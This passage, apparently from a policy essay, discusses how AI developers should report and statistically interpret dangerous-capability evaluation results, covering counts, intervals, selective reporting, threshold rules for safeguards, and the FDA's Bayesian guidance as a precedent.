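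For the largest developers, these are small amounts. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU safety chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply. The chapter also lets smaller companies give less detail in their model reports. That exception makes sense for long descriptions and complicated analyses, but it shouldn't extend to the number of attempts, because a small company's trial is likely to be small too, and readers need the count most when a trial is small.

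Some details of a dangerous-capability evaluation could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. Counts will seldom need to be withheld, since an attacker can't learn from "3 of 10" how the model succeeded.

### Gaming the analysis

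A developer required to report an interval may pick the method that gives the most convenient one. For Team A, the upper end of the interval ranges from zero to 30.8%, depending on the method. A hierarchical model involves even more choices. A regulator could reduce this problem by naming a default method and requiring developers to justify any other before they see the results. If the counts are public, anyone who distrusts the chosen method can try another.

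Selective reporting is harder to prevent. If a model's true rate is 10% and a developer runs five separate trials of ten attempts each, there is an 88% chance that at least one trial has no successes. If the developer publishes only that trial, the report will be misleading even though its count and interval are correct. A reporting requirement must therefore cover every trial, including those the developer stopped early or later decided were flawed. The EU requirement to submit all relevant results helps, as long as developers can't exclude unfavorable results as irrelevant.

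### Wide ranges and convenient decisions

If ten attempts produce no successes, the interval for the success rate includes both 1% and 20%. A developer that wants to release the model can point out that the rate may well be 1%, and someone who opposes the release can say that it may be 20%, so either side can use the interval to defend a decision it had already made.

The ten attempts do leave this open, and hiding the range would only conceal that. It helps to decide beforehand what will happen if the range crosses the threshold, which might be adding safeguards, running more attempts, or releasing the model only to a few users. McCaslin and colleagues cover this in their checklist with items on which results would rule a capability in or out. They also want reports to state what evidence would show a conclusion to be wrong, and whether the developer wrote this down before the test.

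### Counts, an interval or a hierarchical analysis

A rule could require any of three levels of detail. The simplest is the raw counts, with successes and attempts given for each task and each trial. A total such as "twelve successes in 100" isn't enough if the hundred attempts come from ten tasks, because the model may have solved one task every time and another twice. Developers should also report the conditions and anything the trials shared, such as a grader. All of this fits in a small table, which a reader can use to repeat almost any of the calculations described so far.

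Counts alone are less useful to a minister or journalist who doesn't know what ten failures imply. An interval helps such readers, and a rule can easily require one with a stated method and level. The interval should come with the counts and a sentence on what it leaves out.

A full hierarchical analysis is most useful when there are many tasks or trials. Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Their models also estimate how difficult each question is for AI systems, which can help evaluators find faulty questions. In a set of hard science questions, those estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers had assigned, which evaluators could not have learned from simple averages.

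Requiring a hierarchical analysis of only two or three trials would be a mistake. The prior on tau largely determines the prediction for a new team, so a developer could meet the requirement and still choose the prediction by choosing the prior. A better rule would require everyone to report the counts and ask for a hierarchical analysis only where there are enough tasks or trials to estimate how much they vary.

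### Three ways to apply a 10% threshold

Even complete reporting doesn't settle what a regulator should do. Suppose a model needs an extra safeguard if its success rate is too high. One rule requires the safeguard if the posterior mean, under a flat prior, is above 10%. A stricter rule requires it unless the 95% upper bound is below 10%. A third rule uses no threshold and compares the expected damage with the cost of the safeguard.

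For the third rule, assume that an attacker will make ten attempts, that the first success causes $10 million of damage, and that further successes add no more damage. The safeguard costs $3 million and always works.

| Result | Posterior mean | 95% upper bound | Expected damage | Rules that require the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 8.3% | 25.9% | $4.8 million | Upper bound, expected damage |
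| 1 of 10 | 16.7% | 39.4% | $7.4 million | All three |
| 0 of 29 | 3.2% | 9.8% | $2.5 million | None |
| 2 of 61 | 4.8% | Just under 10% | $3.7 million | Expected damage |

The mean rule is the easiest to pass. A developer needs only nine attempts without a success, or five with Jeffreys' prior. If a developer could choose a prior with a mean of 5%, its model would pass with no attempts. This rule therefore needs a fixed prior, and preferably a minimum number of attempts.

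The upper-bound rule makes the developer show that the rate is low. That suits a claim that a dangerous capability is absent, but safe models can also fail the rule. With 29 planned attempts, a model with a true rate of 1% would fail a quarter of the time. The rule also ignores how much harm a success would do, so it treats a 10% chance of a minor fraud the same as a 10% chance of an epidemic.

A rule based on expected damage accounts for the consequences, so it can be stricter or more lenient than the 10% threshold. In the table, two successes in 61 attempts satisfy the upper-bound rule, but the expected damage is more than the safeguard costs. If the attacker could make only one attempt, the expected damage would be less than $2 million in every row, and the safeguard would never be worth buying. With one attempt and a safeguard that cost $1 million, this rule would be the same as the mean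 rule.

Expected damage is the best guide in principle, but it requires estimates of the damage and the number of attackers, which may be far more uncertain than the success rate. Developers also have an interest in low estimates. A regulator that can't defend such estimates might reasonably use an upper bound on the success rate and set the threshold lower for worse harms.

None of the three rules in the table accounts for differences between testers, so a regulator would also have to decide whether to apply its rule to the best-performing team's result or to an average across teams.

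### How readers react to stated uncertainty

Developers may worry that readers will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Some participants read a plain figure, while others read the same kind of figure with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it was uncertain.

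People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly. Verbal warnings caused most of that fall, and numerical ranges had little effect. This is encouraging evidence for reporting "0 to 26%" instead of "the true rate may be higher". But the participants were members of the public who read about subjects such as unemployment and didn't have to decide whether to release a product. A range of 26 percentage points is also much wider than the ranges in most official statistics.

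Uncertainty may affect decisions more than it affects trust. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. The first choice implies that red is more probable than black. In the second pair of bets, yellow wins either way, so the second choice implies that black is more probable than red. People seem to prefer the bets whose chances they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. Ellsberg had asked colleagues such questions without running a controlled experiment. He reported that some kept their choices after thinking them over, including Savage, whose theory the choices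 violate.

A regulator with the same tendency might prefer a model with a well-measured rate of 10% to one with an estimated rate of 8% and a wide range, even for a decision about a single attempt, where only the mean matters. This could punish openness, because a developer that publishes only a percentage may seem safer than one that publishes its range. That is a reason to require a range from every developer, so that regulators compare ranges with ranges. It may also be a reason to report the mean beside the range, so that a reader who needs a single number doesn't use the upper end.

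### The FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar problem with medical devices. A company testing a new version of a device may want to use results from earlier versions so the new trial can be smaller. The agency's 2010 *Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Statistics in Medical Device Clinical Trials* allows this, including through hierarchical models that partially pool the new trial with old ones. The guidance is not binding, but companies have good reason to follow it because they need the agency's approval.

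The FDA guards against convenient priors mainly by advising companies to discuss their prior information and analysis with the agency before the trial begins. It also advises them to calculate, usually by simulation, how often the planned analysis would wrongly declare a device successful.

The same check would work for a test of an AI model. Suppose a developer may claim that a capability is absent if the posterior probability of a rate below 10% is at least 95%. With a flat prior, this takes 28 attempts without a success. A developer who argues that earlier models were safe might propose a Beta(1, 19) prior instead, which is equivalent to adding 18 failures to the flat prior. Ten attempts without a success would then be enough, and Team A could make the claim. But a model with a true rate of exactly 10% would pass 35% of the time. The FDA also recommends calculating the probability of the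 claim under the prior alone. Here it is 86%, so the prior supplies most of the required 95%.

Earlier results are probably a better guide for medical devices than for AI models. The FDA's guidance notes that devices usually act physically and locally, so a small change may have predictable effects. A new version of an AI model may have abilities the old one lacked. For example, the second version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on an industrial control system, which the first version never did. In that case, a prior based on earlier models would make the new one look safer than it is.

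The FDA can also refuse to approve a device and demand the underlying data. A developer that only publishes an analysis plan, which nobody has the authority to reject, would be following only the easier part of this precedent.
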